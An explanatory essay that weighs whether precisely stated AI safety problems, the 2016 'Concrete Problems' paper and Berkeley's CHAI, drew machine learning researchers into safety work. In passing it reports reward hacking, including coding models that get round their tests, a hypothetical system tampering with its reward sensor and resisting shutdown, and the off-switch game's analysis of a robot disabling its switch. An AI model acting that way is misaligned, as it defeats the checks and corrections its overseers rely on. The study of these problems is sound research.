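# Did Publishable Safety Problems Recruit Machine Learning Researchers? The Evidence

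## The recruiting claim and how it can be tested

AI safety research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend, and to keep their failures from doing serious harm. Since about 2016, funders and researchers have argued that the field would gain people if it offered publishable safety problems, meaning questions about AI safety that are precise enough to study and write up as an ordinary machine learning paper. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.) The question is whether such problems drew in machine learning researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. Safety's share of accepted papers at the three main machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% so far in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), and most of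 the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations, much as the argument would predict. But very little of the evidence shows what those researchers would have done otherwise, and large language models gave many of them a practical reason to work on safety anyway.

### Safety research and the machine learning career

Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, explained AI safety using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or cover a mess with something it cannot see through and so appear to have finished. These accidents are small, but the larger worry is the same kind of fault in far more capable systems. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described such a system in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016. It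 learns to maximise a reward signal, discovers that it can tamper with the sensor reporting the reward, and then has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing it. Such a system could look safe in testing and go wrong only in use. The severe risks that interested Karnofsky were accidents and misuse on the scale of a global catastrophe.

Few machine learning researchers had a professional reason to work on safety problems. Their careers depend on publishing at conferences, which matter more than journals in the field, as *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) pointed out. Accepted papers determine whether professors get tenure, when students graduate and what jobs they can hope for, according to *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020), a report from a workshop at NeurIPS 2019. The main conferences are NeurIPS (formerly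 NIPS), ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS alone received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up from 9,122 in 2021, and it accepts about a quarter, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026).

Companies were also recruiting at the conferences by 2016, according to the interviews in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reported that companies were starting to consider publication at the top conferences in performance reviews. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the average output of an AI faculty member above 4.5 papers a year, double the rate of a decade before. Most of these figures postdate 2016, when the field was smaller and presumably less frantic, but the incentive was similar. A student who spends a year on a subject that reviewers do not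 recognise may have nothing to show for it. Sodhani and colleagues complained that reviewers wanted papers to be both novel and state-of-the-art, but a paper on a subject without a benchmark has no state of the art to beat.

Safety looked like such a subject. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the early ideas about ultraintelligent machines as purely speculative, with no formal framework or observations behind them. More formal work began in the 2000s, yet Olah still found most of the discussion in 2016 "very hypothetical and speculative". In *Diary of a Doomer*, a serial memoir from 2026, a machine learning professor recalls joining the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013, finding that labmates had hardly thought about the risk, and being openly mocked for arguing that it was real. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*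 started a conversation in 2014, but researchers often dismissed it as philosophy, according to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*. Even Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the main AI textbook and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, had little influence among deep learning researchers, who dismissed him as part of the older, pre-learning school. Conn (2016), who watched that summer's four White House symposia on AI, notes in *Transcript* that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

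Hostility was perhaps not the main obstacle, though. In the months before his post, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 researchers outside their circle for a conversation, seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question, and those with views seemed broadly supportive. The sample understates scepticism a little, since a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. Still, the responses fit Karnofsky's view that the field's culture and institutions gave researchers little incentive to engage. If he was right, changing what researchers could publish might recruit people whom arguments had not.

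### What Karnofsky claimed

Karnofsky gave several reasons for working on concrete technical challenges early. Solutions might directly reduce the risk of accidents from later systems, or lead to techniques that would. The work might clarify what properties people should want in present-day systems. It also "could help to build up the community" of people who would eventually handle the longer-term risks, which he thought would be difficult without such challenges. The following month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five of them, and Karnofsky added a reference to it.

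The last of his reasons is the recruiting claim, which is separate from the direct value of the research. A paper on vases and cleaning robots could contribute nothing to the safety of any later system and still bring its author into a field where they do something important ten years later. Karnofsky acknowledged that even if the particular work his organisation funded proved useless, a larger field might still be useful. He added that the plan would succeed best if the people it supported were doing good and plausibly useful work. Conversely, an excellent safety paper has direct value but recruits nobody if its author was going to write it anyway.

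His sentence also contains two claims. The weaker one is that concrete problems help to build a community. The stronger one is that building a community without them would be hard, which implies that money, good arguments and worry about AI would not have been enough.

By 2017 the funder's declared strategy was field-building, meaning efforts to increase the number or quality of people working on a subject. Dewey thought that machine learning departments already contained people with the right skills, and that the quickest way to get experts was to find PhD students who had most of those skills and start them on safety problems. He also described a chicken-and-egg difficulty. A field needs professors who can host students, students who want the topic, and workshops where they can meet, but each is hard to get without the others. On this view, publishable problems would be one ingredient among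 several and would not be enough to recruit researchers by themselves. Dewey preferred to make grants through long personal contact with professors, because the problems his organisation cared about were "a little bit difficult to communicate about".

Precise statements can plausibly redirect a field. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, examined widely recognised agenda-shifting papers, including "Concrete Problems", and found that they typically gave other researchers something to build on, test against or contest, such as a benchmark proposal or a measurement protocol. But Yang and colleagues picked papers already famous for changing the agenda, so their comparison cannot show how many equally precise proposals went unnoticed.

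### Where the chain can break

For a publishable problem to do what Karnofsky hoped, a researcher must see it, write a first paper on it, move their career towards safety, stay there, and work on problems that matter for severe risks. If half of the researchers who reached each step completed it, about three in a hundred would complete all five.

Even a researcher who likes a safety problem may never write a first paper on it. The third part of *Diary of a Doomer* describes a period when students wanted to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Changing the direction of a career is harder still. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to funding for particular topics, and found that it takes a substantial amount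 of money to shift a scientist's direction even slightly. Machine learning researchers may switch more easily than biomedical ones, who have laboratories to refit. But publishing one safety paper between two papers on computer vision takes little commitment, so it is weak evidence that a researcher has changed fields.

*Recruitment* means that a researcher who would otherwise have worked on something else moves a substantial part of their work to AI safety. The *counterfactual* is what they would have done without the paper, centre, course or grant in question. *Retention* means that someone who entered safety work is still doing it some years later.

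People also enter for different reasons. In *concern-first entry*, a researcher worries about AI risk and then looks for a problem to work on. *Diary of a Doomer* describes one such case, in which its author went into deep learning largely out of fear of human extinction, years before there was much to publish. In *problem-first entry*, a researcher comes because a research problem is interesting or publishable, and becomes concerned about risk later or not at all. The recruiting claim is mostly about problem-first entry. It can also apply to some extent to researchers who are already worried, because they still need papers to graduate, and a publishable problem may let them act on their concern.

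Even if researchers entered safety because a problem attracted them, that does not by itself confirm the claim. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, surprisingly few AI researchers came to safety out of intellectual curiosity. They came from about 2020 onwards because alignment methods had practical uses in large language models, and most of them did not seriously engage with the risk of extinction. These people did enter through a problem, but a new technology had made it pressing, and they might have found it without anyone's research agenda. This is one observer's memory, and the motives of thousands of people surely varied. Still, when someone says "I came for the problem", it remains open who or what made that problem attractive.

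Critics have objected most strongly to the last step, from safety work in general to work that matters for severe risks. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for publishable problems on the grounds that vagueness may be keeping out extraordinary researchers who already think the subject important, and that peer-reviewed papers force people to produce concrete solutions. One commenter replied that the need to publish pushes academics towards current systems and subproblems they can finish quickly, and away from the core difficulty. Another thought that the rare people capable of a breakthrough would find their way to the hard version of the problem without anyone simplifying it for them. If that is right, publishable problems could recruit many people but miss most of those capable of a breakthrough. The post's author answered that researchers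 usually know how far they can simplify, and that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail. Neither side had data. The objection doesn't affect the earlier steps, however, and one critic conceded that it might be useful to bring people in without talk of extinction, because they can be persuaded later.

*Relabelling* is a different failure, in which a researcher describes existing work, or work they would have done anyway, as safety work. A commenter on the same post predicted that a university with money for a safety professorship would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the right words to its press releases. Milder cases are hard to judge. Dewey was pleased that academics at an early workshop for grantees "quickly jumped on board", exploring ideas close to their previous fields from an angle nearer to what he thought alignment required. This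 could have been the first stage of recruitment or old work under a new label, and nobody at the workshop could have known which.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Safety research may have grown for several reasons besides publishable problems, including the commercial need for language models that follow instructions, the expansion of machine learning overall, philanthropic money, jobs at AI companies, and rising alarm among senior researchers. Any estimate of recruitment has to subtract the growth these would have produced on their own.

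An imagined programme costs $1.5 million and takes 100 machine learning students, 60 of whom work in safety three years later. If 45 of those 60 would have done so without the programme, it added only 15 people to the field.

| Would have entered safety anyway | Net gain | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | $37,500 |
| 45 | 15 | $100,000 |
| 55 | 5 | $300,000 |

The programme's organisers could truthfully announce 60 safety researchers in every row, but the gain varies eightfold from row to row. It could also be negative, if 65 researchers would have entered without the programme and the programme put some of them off.

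Suppose the organisers follow 100 similar students who did not take part and find 45 of them in safety, 15 fewer than in the programme. Those 15 can't all be credited to publishable problems, because programmes also offer stipends, mentors and friends with the same interests, and any of these might have recruited people. Some of the 15 may also have only relabelled their work. If 6 of them are doing the research they would have done anyway and calling it safety, the true gain is 9. To catch this, somebody has to read what people worked on before and after, and ignore what they called it.

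A lottery among qualified applicants would give the best estimate of the missing number, because only chance would decide who got in. Without a lottery, one can compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. Myers did something similar with grants. According to the study's appendix, Myers grouped applications by disease, scientific field and year, so that proposals competing for the same money could help show what would have happened without it.

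Machine learning conferences offer a similar accidental experiment. Arbuzov and colleagues recount that NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of papers to two independent committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Acceptance near the cutoff is therefore largely luck. Someone could follow first-time safety authors whose papers fell just above or below the cutoff and see which of them wrote a second safety paper. That would test whether publication keeps people in the field, but it would not show why they wrote the first paper.

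Most of the available evidence is weaker. Participants can say what they think they would have done without the programme, which at least addresses the right question. But people are unsure about careers they did not have, and a grateful fellow has some reason to credit the fellowship. In the invented programme, if the answers are ten people too high or too low, the net gain could be anywhere from 5 to 25. Career histories help to expose relabelling and measure retention. They can also make some counterfactuals more believable than others. For example, a student who had already founded a safety reading group would probably have entered the field without the programme.

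Counts of papers, alumni or workshop attendees give the 60 but not the 45, so they cannot supply the number. Dewey hoped that tracking the field's growth would let his organisation tell which interventions were making a difference. Tracking can show when the field grew, which can rule out some explanations, but a rise after a grant does not show that the grant caused it. Surveys of researchers who stayed out can identify what keeps them away, including a lack of problems they could publish on, but cannot show that those who say a better problem would tempt them would actually move.

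## The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, a month after Karnofsky argued that concrete technical challenges would help build a community of safety researchers. It ought to be a favourable case for the recruiting claim, because it set out five problems, explained how to start on each, and had backing from Google and OpenAI. It seems to have helped some people who already worried about AI find something to work on, but there is much less evidence that it drew in researchers who weren't already worried.

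### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

The six authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain (Google's deep learning group); John Schulman of OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by the poor design of a machine learning system. They were especially interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system (called an agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to get more of it.

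"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may reward the wrong thing, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. Or the designer may know what to reward but be unable to check it often enough (scalable oversight). Even with the right reward, an agent can do harm while it is still learning (safe exploration) or when the world differs from its training data (distributional shift).

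| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | An experiment to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | Knock over a vase that stands in its way | Give an agent a simple goal in a room full of vases, rearrange them every round, and see whether it learns to avoid them without instructions |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Shut its eyes, if it earns reward for seeing no mess | Let an agent distort its own perception, and see whether it still pursues the goal outside |
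| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask about every object | Reveal the reward in only 10% of rounds, and see whether the agent learns nearly as fast |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens | Build a set of toy worlds with traps that a clever agent could foresee |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use factory-strength chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and see whether it knows how unsure to be about noisy or accented speech |

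Amodei was fairly optimistic about the robot itself. In the interview Conn published that August, he called it a kind of parable about how subtle human preferences can be. The robot should throw away a ticket for yesterday's concert but keep one for tomorrow's, and it would not be worth buying if it had to ask its owner about every scrap of paper.

### What a researcher could do with the problems

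Side effects show how a worry about robots can become a research question. One could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings by subtracting from its reward some multiple of *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. But then the robot would also resist changes it didn't cause, such as people moving their own chairs. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may mean dropping it. The distance is also hard to define, because a spinning fan may count as constantly changing or as not changing at all, depending on how one describes the room. Amodei and colleagues covered all of this in a few paragraphs, which gave readers a definition to improve and a way to test the improvement with few resources.

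Distributional shift was already a mathematical subject. A system may learn from data with distribution *p*₀ and then be used on data with distribution *p*\*. If the right answer *y* depends on the input *x* in the same way in both settings, so that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), researchers can estimate the system's performance in the new setting by weighting each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). For example, if noisy recordings make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the data in use, each noisy recording counts ten times. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, because a few examples then get very large weights. Researchers also can't test the assumption without knowing the right answers in the new setting, so the method can fail without warning. Machine learning researchers would recognise these problems as gaps in an existing literature,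 and a student could explain them to a supervisor who had no interest in superintelligence.

Most of the suggested experiments also produce a score, such as how many vases are left unbroken or how quickly the agent learns. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a set of toy worlds for safe exploration might serve as a benchmark, as the bAbI tasks did for question answering. With a benchmark, researchers could satisfy reviewers who wanted to see them beat the state of the art.

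But the links to existing research make the paper's influence harder to measure. Amodei and colleagues thought that safe exploration was probably the most studied of the five problems, and distributional shift touched on so many fields that they did not try to review them all. Researchers had worked on both for years without calling it AI safety, and after 2016 they could relabel their work without changing it. There was less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and the work on reward hacking was mostly theoretical. A new experimental paper on either is therefore better evidence that a researcher had changed direction, although it still doesn't show why.

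### What the authors hoped for

The clearest statement of a recruiting aim is in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which Christiano wrote with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. They noted that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible yet, and hoped the problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research", at OpenAI or elsewhere. Olah, writing for Google, wanted to ground the concerns in real machine learning research and keep collaborating with other groups, but he did not ask anybody to change fields.

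Amodei said in Conn's transcript that he had found a gap between two bodies of writing. Machine learning researchers had published on particular failures, often for one application and without referring to each other's work. Outside the field, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (a writer who had warned for years about machines more intelligent than people) discussed the far future. Amodei wanted something general that still applied to systems people were building. He described the paper as partly a review and partly an agenda, and he and his co-authors intended to follow it with papers of their own.

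The reception encouraged Amodei. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had publicly dismissed long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that much of the earlier scepticism had been about vagueness, and that the paper had made the problem concrete enough that "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". Since joining OpenAI that summer, he had also heard from a number of people who wanted to work on these topics, both newcomers to machine learning and people who had been in the field for a while. His account is the closest thing to direct evidence of recruitment from 2016. But he did not say how many people there were, whether they had read the paper, or what they did next, and people who wanted to work on safety had an obvious reason to tell him because he was hiring for it.

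He did not expect to persuade the whole field, and he did not mind if even a large fraction of researchers left safety to others, as long as enough people worked on it. He hoped for the usual dynamic, in which interesting results attract more researchers until a subject becomes crowded and some of them leave. On this view, published results draw researchers in, and an agenda paper only starts that process.

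In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), an interviewer reasonably asked why anybody would need to encourage this research, since companies already want their systems to do what people intend. Amodei replied that safety and transparency have short-run benefits but larger long-run ones, so companies will tend to invest too little in them. He added that the field had many more promising directions than researchers, and that what researchers explored depended heavily on what interested them. If he was right about that, an appealing problem could easily attract researchers, but it could lose them just as easily.

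### Citations and recruits

Other researchers have cited the paper a great deal, but a citation is little evidence that it changed someone's career. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, started from the paper's classification of safety problems because it is so commonly cited. They compared three of the five problems with real cases to find what the classification left out. Their citation shows that the paper mattered, but they were criticising it, so it would be odd to count them as recruits. They also report that Amodei and colleagues surveyed 170 papers. Those included work on Mars rovers and econometrics, and being cited did not turn most of their authors into safety researchers. Similarly, a citation of the 2016 paper may come from a convert, a critic, or someone who needed a background reference for a paper on robust vision.

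Even the work that followed the agenda most closely may not have brought in anyone new. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a suite of small simulated worlds for testing agents, with tasks on side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration, much as the 2016 paper had suggested. All eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, which had published safety research before "Concrete Problems" appeared. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, in 2014. "Concrete Problems" may well have shaped what this group built, but at least some of its members already worked on safety.

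The clearest case of the paper changing what someone did comes from around 2018. A second-year doctoral student who worked on molecules had become convinced that AI could put everyone in danger, and noticed a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Applicants had to propose a research project, but the student had not read any AI safety results. The student opened "Concrete Problems", picked the most interesting of its five problems, had an idea after about twenty minutes, and ran experiments to look for flaws in it. The proposal won the student the internship. The student then moved to a new adviser, at some financial risk, because the old one disagreed about how important AI safety was.

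This was concern-first entry, and the student might have reached safety research without the paper. But the student had planned to study for years before attempting any, and the paper seems to have removed that delay by offering a problem that a newcomer could make progress on in an afternoon. The change of career came after this first piece of safety research. One story can't show how common this was, but it shows how a publishable problem can help someone who is already concerned about safety.

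Irpan (2024) comes closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. After eight years in robotics at Google, Alex Irpan moved to DeepMind's safety team. Safety work had not appealed to him in the early 2010s because it was so theoretical, and although he enjoyed the mathematics, he doubted that any of it would matter. By 2024 there was plenty of work outside theory, which suited his skills better, and he was interested in how to create agents that choose good actions. So an experienced machine learning researcher moved into safety once the problems had become practical. But Irpan did not mention "Concrete Problems" as a reason, and he moved eight years after it came out. His other reasons included wanting a change, expecting software agents built on language models to arrive before general-purpose robots, and putting the chance of AI wrecking everything at about 2%, which he thought was worth taking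 seriously. He had also been in contact with effective altruism (a movement that funds much work on AI risk) since around 2015. The paper may have helped to create the kind of research that he later joined, but his account doesn't establish whether it did.

Other entrants of the period wanted to help before they had a particular problem in mind. Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer*. He enjoyed building things and wanted to help shape the development of AI, so he prepared for six weeks and got an engineering job at OpenAI. He came from the field that Karnofsky hoped to recruit from, but neither of his reasons has much to do with publishable problems. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) repeats the central argument of "Concrete Problems", that one can take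 the risks seriously without getting into philosophy, and puts the paper at the top of a list of good examples. That is evidence that the argument spread among people who wanted more safety researchers, but not that it brought any into the field.

In July 2017, a year after the paper, OpenAI's safety team consisted of two of the paper's authors, Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks, Amodei told Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. OpenAI, one of the two companies that had promoted the paper, had about 55 people in total. It hired slowly and carefully, and a small team there does not rule out recruits at universities. But the interest that Amodei had reported the previous August had not yet led to many jobs.

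### The six authors

At least three of the authors had shown an interest in AI risk before they wrote the paper, so it would be a mistake to count the authors as recruits. Steinhardt wrote about the safety of AI systems in a 2015 essay that the paper cites. According to *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), he also had a recommended grant of $88,050 from the Future of Life Institute for a summer programme in reasoning, intended to help make the next generation of AI researchers more thoughtful and safety-conscious. Christiano had been writing on his blog about how to control AI systems, and the paper's discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily on one of his essays.

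Amodei's case is more mixed. He had known of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for some time and found them thought-provoking, but he traced his own interest to faults he had seen at work. Speech recognisers that did well on clean American English did terribly on accented speech, and Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. This sounds much like problem-first entry, although the problems came from products and he knew of them before the paper was written. It is less clear when Olah, Schulman and Mané became concerned. Amodei recalled that all six turned out to share a general perspective, which suggests that the paper expressed views they already held.

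The authors were also not independent of the funder whose claim the paper might seem to confirm. Amodei and Karnofsky had once been roommates, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Steinhardt became a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. It isn't improper for friends to agree, but these ties make Karnofsky's post and the paper closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

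Most of the six stayed in AI. Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, the month after the paper came out, and later led development of its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He now runs Anthropic, which he founded with Olah and others, as Synthesis AI notes on its company blog. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, in 2025. Christiano left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021. In 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, where he built a research group, and co-wrote a later agenda, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Mané left for SourceCred, a project to reward contributors to open-source software.

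These careers make retention hard to define. Someone who moves from a safety team to lead the development of GPT-3, then founds a company that does safety research and sells some of the world's most capable models, has not exactly left safety, but most of the work is no longer what the 2016 paper described. The same difficulty applies to everyone such a company hires. If all of Anthropic's staff count as safety researchers, the paper's authors have been very successful recruiters. If only those whose own research is on safety count, as the definition of recruitment used here requires, the number is much smaller, and one would also have to subtract any researchers who would have worked on safety elsewhere but ended up making models more capable. Anyone who joined for the salary, the computing power or the company's mission was also not drawn by a publishable problem.

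### Reward hacking after 2016

Reward hacking has perhaps become the most prominent of the five problems. In 2016 the examples were mostly curiosities. Amodei and colleagues mentioned an evolutionary program that was meant to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They also warned that an agent could exploit errors in a reward learned from data, and that glitches that were harmless at the time might become serious as systems grew more complicated. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting the problem in their own language models. Some coding models, rewarded in training for passing tests, had learned to get round the tests or to write programs that worked only on the cases being tested. Steinhardt has also continued to work on reward hacking, which his Future of Life Institute profile lists among his current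 projects.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped give researchers a common name for this problem, and it presented failures that looked like separate blunders as instances of something general. But it was probably not the main reason researchers now study the problem. An engineer whose model cheats on its tests has to deal with that whether or not the paper exists. Interest also surged only around 2020, with large language models. If the paper had been the main attraction, more of the growth would probably have come earlier.

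The other problems offer a rough comparison, since all five had the same authors, date and publicity. The problem of side effects was listed first in the paper, came with a simple experiment and had little earlier work to compete with, so it should have appealed to students looking for a topic. Yet it seems to have drawn much less research than reward hacking. The obvious difference is that companies kept encountering reward hacking in products they wanted to sell. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since some problems may simply be more fruitful than others, but it counts against the idea that stating a problem precisely is enough to attract many researchers.

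The authors did help create that commercial demand. Their section on scalable oversight suggested teaching an agent to play Atari games with very few reward signals, and then letting people supply the rewards for something harder. Within about a year, Amodei, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had made a method of this kind work. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* describes how they showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and trained a model to predict the answers, so that the system needed to ask only when it was most uncertain. Irpan lists this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the safety research that led to ChatGPT. The authors may therefore have brought more people into safety by helping to make language models useful than by describing problems for others to solve. The paper doesn't deserve all the credit for this, since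 Christiano had set out much of the thinking behind its oversight section in an earlier essay.

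## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

A student who liked one of the problems in "Concrete Problems" still needed a supervisor and a stipend, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley could offer both. Its researchers wrote up safety problems for the ordinary AI conferences, and about half of the former PhD students it lists went on to safety organisations or to safety teams at AI companies. But the student whose reasons are clearest came because he was worried about AI, and the students most likely to have changed direction because of a problem or a course were at Berkeley before the centre opened.

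### What the funder expected

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. One reason, similar to Karnofsky's, was that a centre would make it much easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, so more of them would enter the field. Open Philanthropy also expected that people already working on safety could give it more time and do better work, though that would not be recruitment. It hoped, too, that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning.

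The grant probably caused the centre to open, or at least to open in 2016. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that money already had a use or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but competition was strong and the decision was months away. None of this shows whether the centre, once open, caused anyone to work on safety.

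Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant does not give the outcome, and the funder does not seem to have published it elsewhere. The spending target was fairly demanding because the grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would have needed nearly as much again from other sources. The reputation target looks easier because only one adviser had to approve. CHAI could have met both targets without changing the direction of anyone's career.

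Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Open Philanthropy also paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with CHAI, to hire machine learning engineers for the collaboration, after professors and students told it that the centre could make more progress with engineering help. Outside fellowships supported some of the students.

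In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training. That is about $2.4 million a year, which alone exceeds the old spending target, though three years after the forecast's deadline. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, since it doubled its support, but CHAI had few other large donors whose opinion might serve as a check. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $17.1 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $120,000, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

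### Papers for the mainstream conferences

CHAI wanted to change how the whole field of AI worked. In what Russell calls the standard model, a designer gives a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In his alternative, the machine tries to help people get the future they prefer, starts out unsure what that is, and treats what people do as evidence. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, argued that this had to become the normal approach in mainstream AI, which would not happen if it stayed within a "relatively small and cloistered" safety community. CHAI therefore aimed most of its papers at the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Russell believed the papers had "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field". Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, repeated the passage word for word.

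CHAI was unusually explicit that its publishing policy was meant to recruit researchers. One goal in the 2020 report is "intellectual recruitment", which meant getting researchers seriously interested in safety and keeping them interested. Another is to connect researchers who were beginning to share CHAI's moral concerns. CHAI was thus trying to attract both people who came to safety through its research problems and people who came through moral concern. It also wanted its members to say openly in their papers that they wanted to reduce risk, because it thought this would make it easier for others to publish and apply for grants.

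Making a safety idea publishable could take a lot of work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, had conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could come to trust each other by being transparent, without getting stuck in an endless loop of "I'll cooperate if I know you will". They found it difficult to state this rigorously enough for peer review. Andrew Critch developed a formal version at MIRI and took it through peer review while at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. The publishing strategy worked as intended, but it didn't recruit anyone in this case because Critch was already working on safety.

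CHAI's paper count is an unreliable measure of how much safety research it produced. Russell reported that its researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The list in the same report includes a general method for combining several learners in deep reinforcement learning, and a test of how much language models know about dozens of academic subjects. Both are reasonable topics for Berkeley professors and their students, who would very likely have worked on them without a safety centre.

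### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student, wrote "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) with Russell and two other CHAI professors, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. The paper dealt with a worry Karnofsky had also raised, that a machine may stop people from switching it off because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier defined *incorrigibility* as a system's resistance to shutdown and repair. "The Off-Switch Game" modeled the problem as a small game between a robot and a person.

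Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a stack of old newspapers. Let *U* be the value of this to the owner, positive if the owner wants the papers gone and negative if the owner was keeping them. The robot does not know *U*, but it assigns probabilities to the possible values. It can throw the papers out at once, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over those probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and let the owner switch it off. An owner who knows *U* will do that only when *U* is negative, so announcing the plan is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

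The quantity max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to pleasing the owner and some to upsetting them. Suppose the robot puts 60% on *U* = 10 and 40% on *U* = −10. Throwing the papers out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the robot disabled its switch, the owner could no longer prevent the bad outcome, and the value would drop back to 2. The robot leaves the switch alone because the owner knows something it doesn't, so it needs no separate rule against tampering.

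The argument weakens if the owner makes mistakes. When the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better to go ahead on its own once *e* is above 0.4. If the robot puts 95% on *U* = 10, that threshold falls to 0.05. A robot that is certain what the owner wants has no incentive to wait, even if it is wrong. Russell conceded that a system with the wrong starting assumptions may come to treat its knowledge of human preferences as perfect, and that it can then still resist shutdown. He said only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem.

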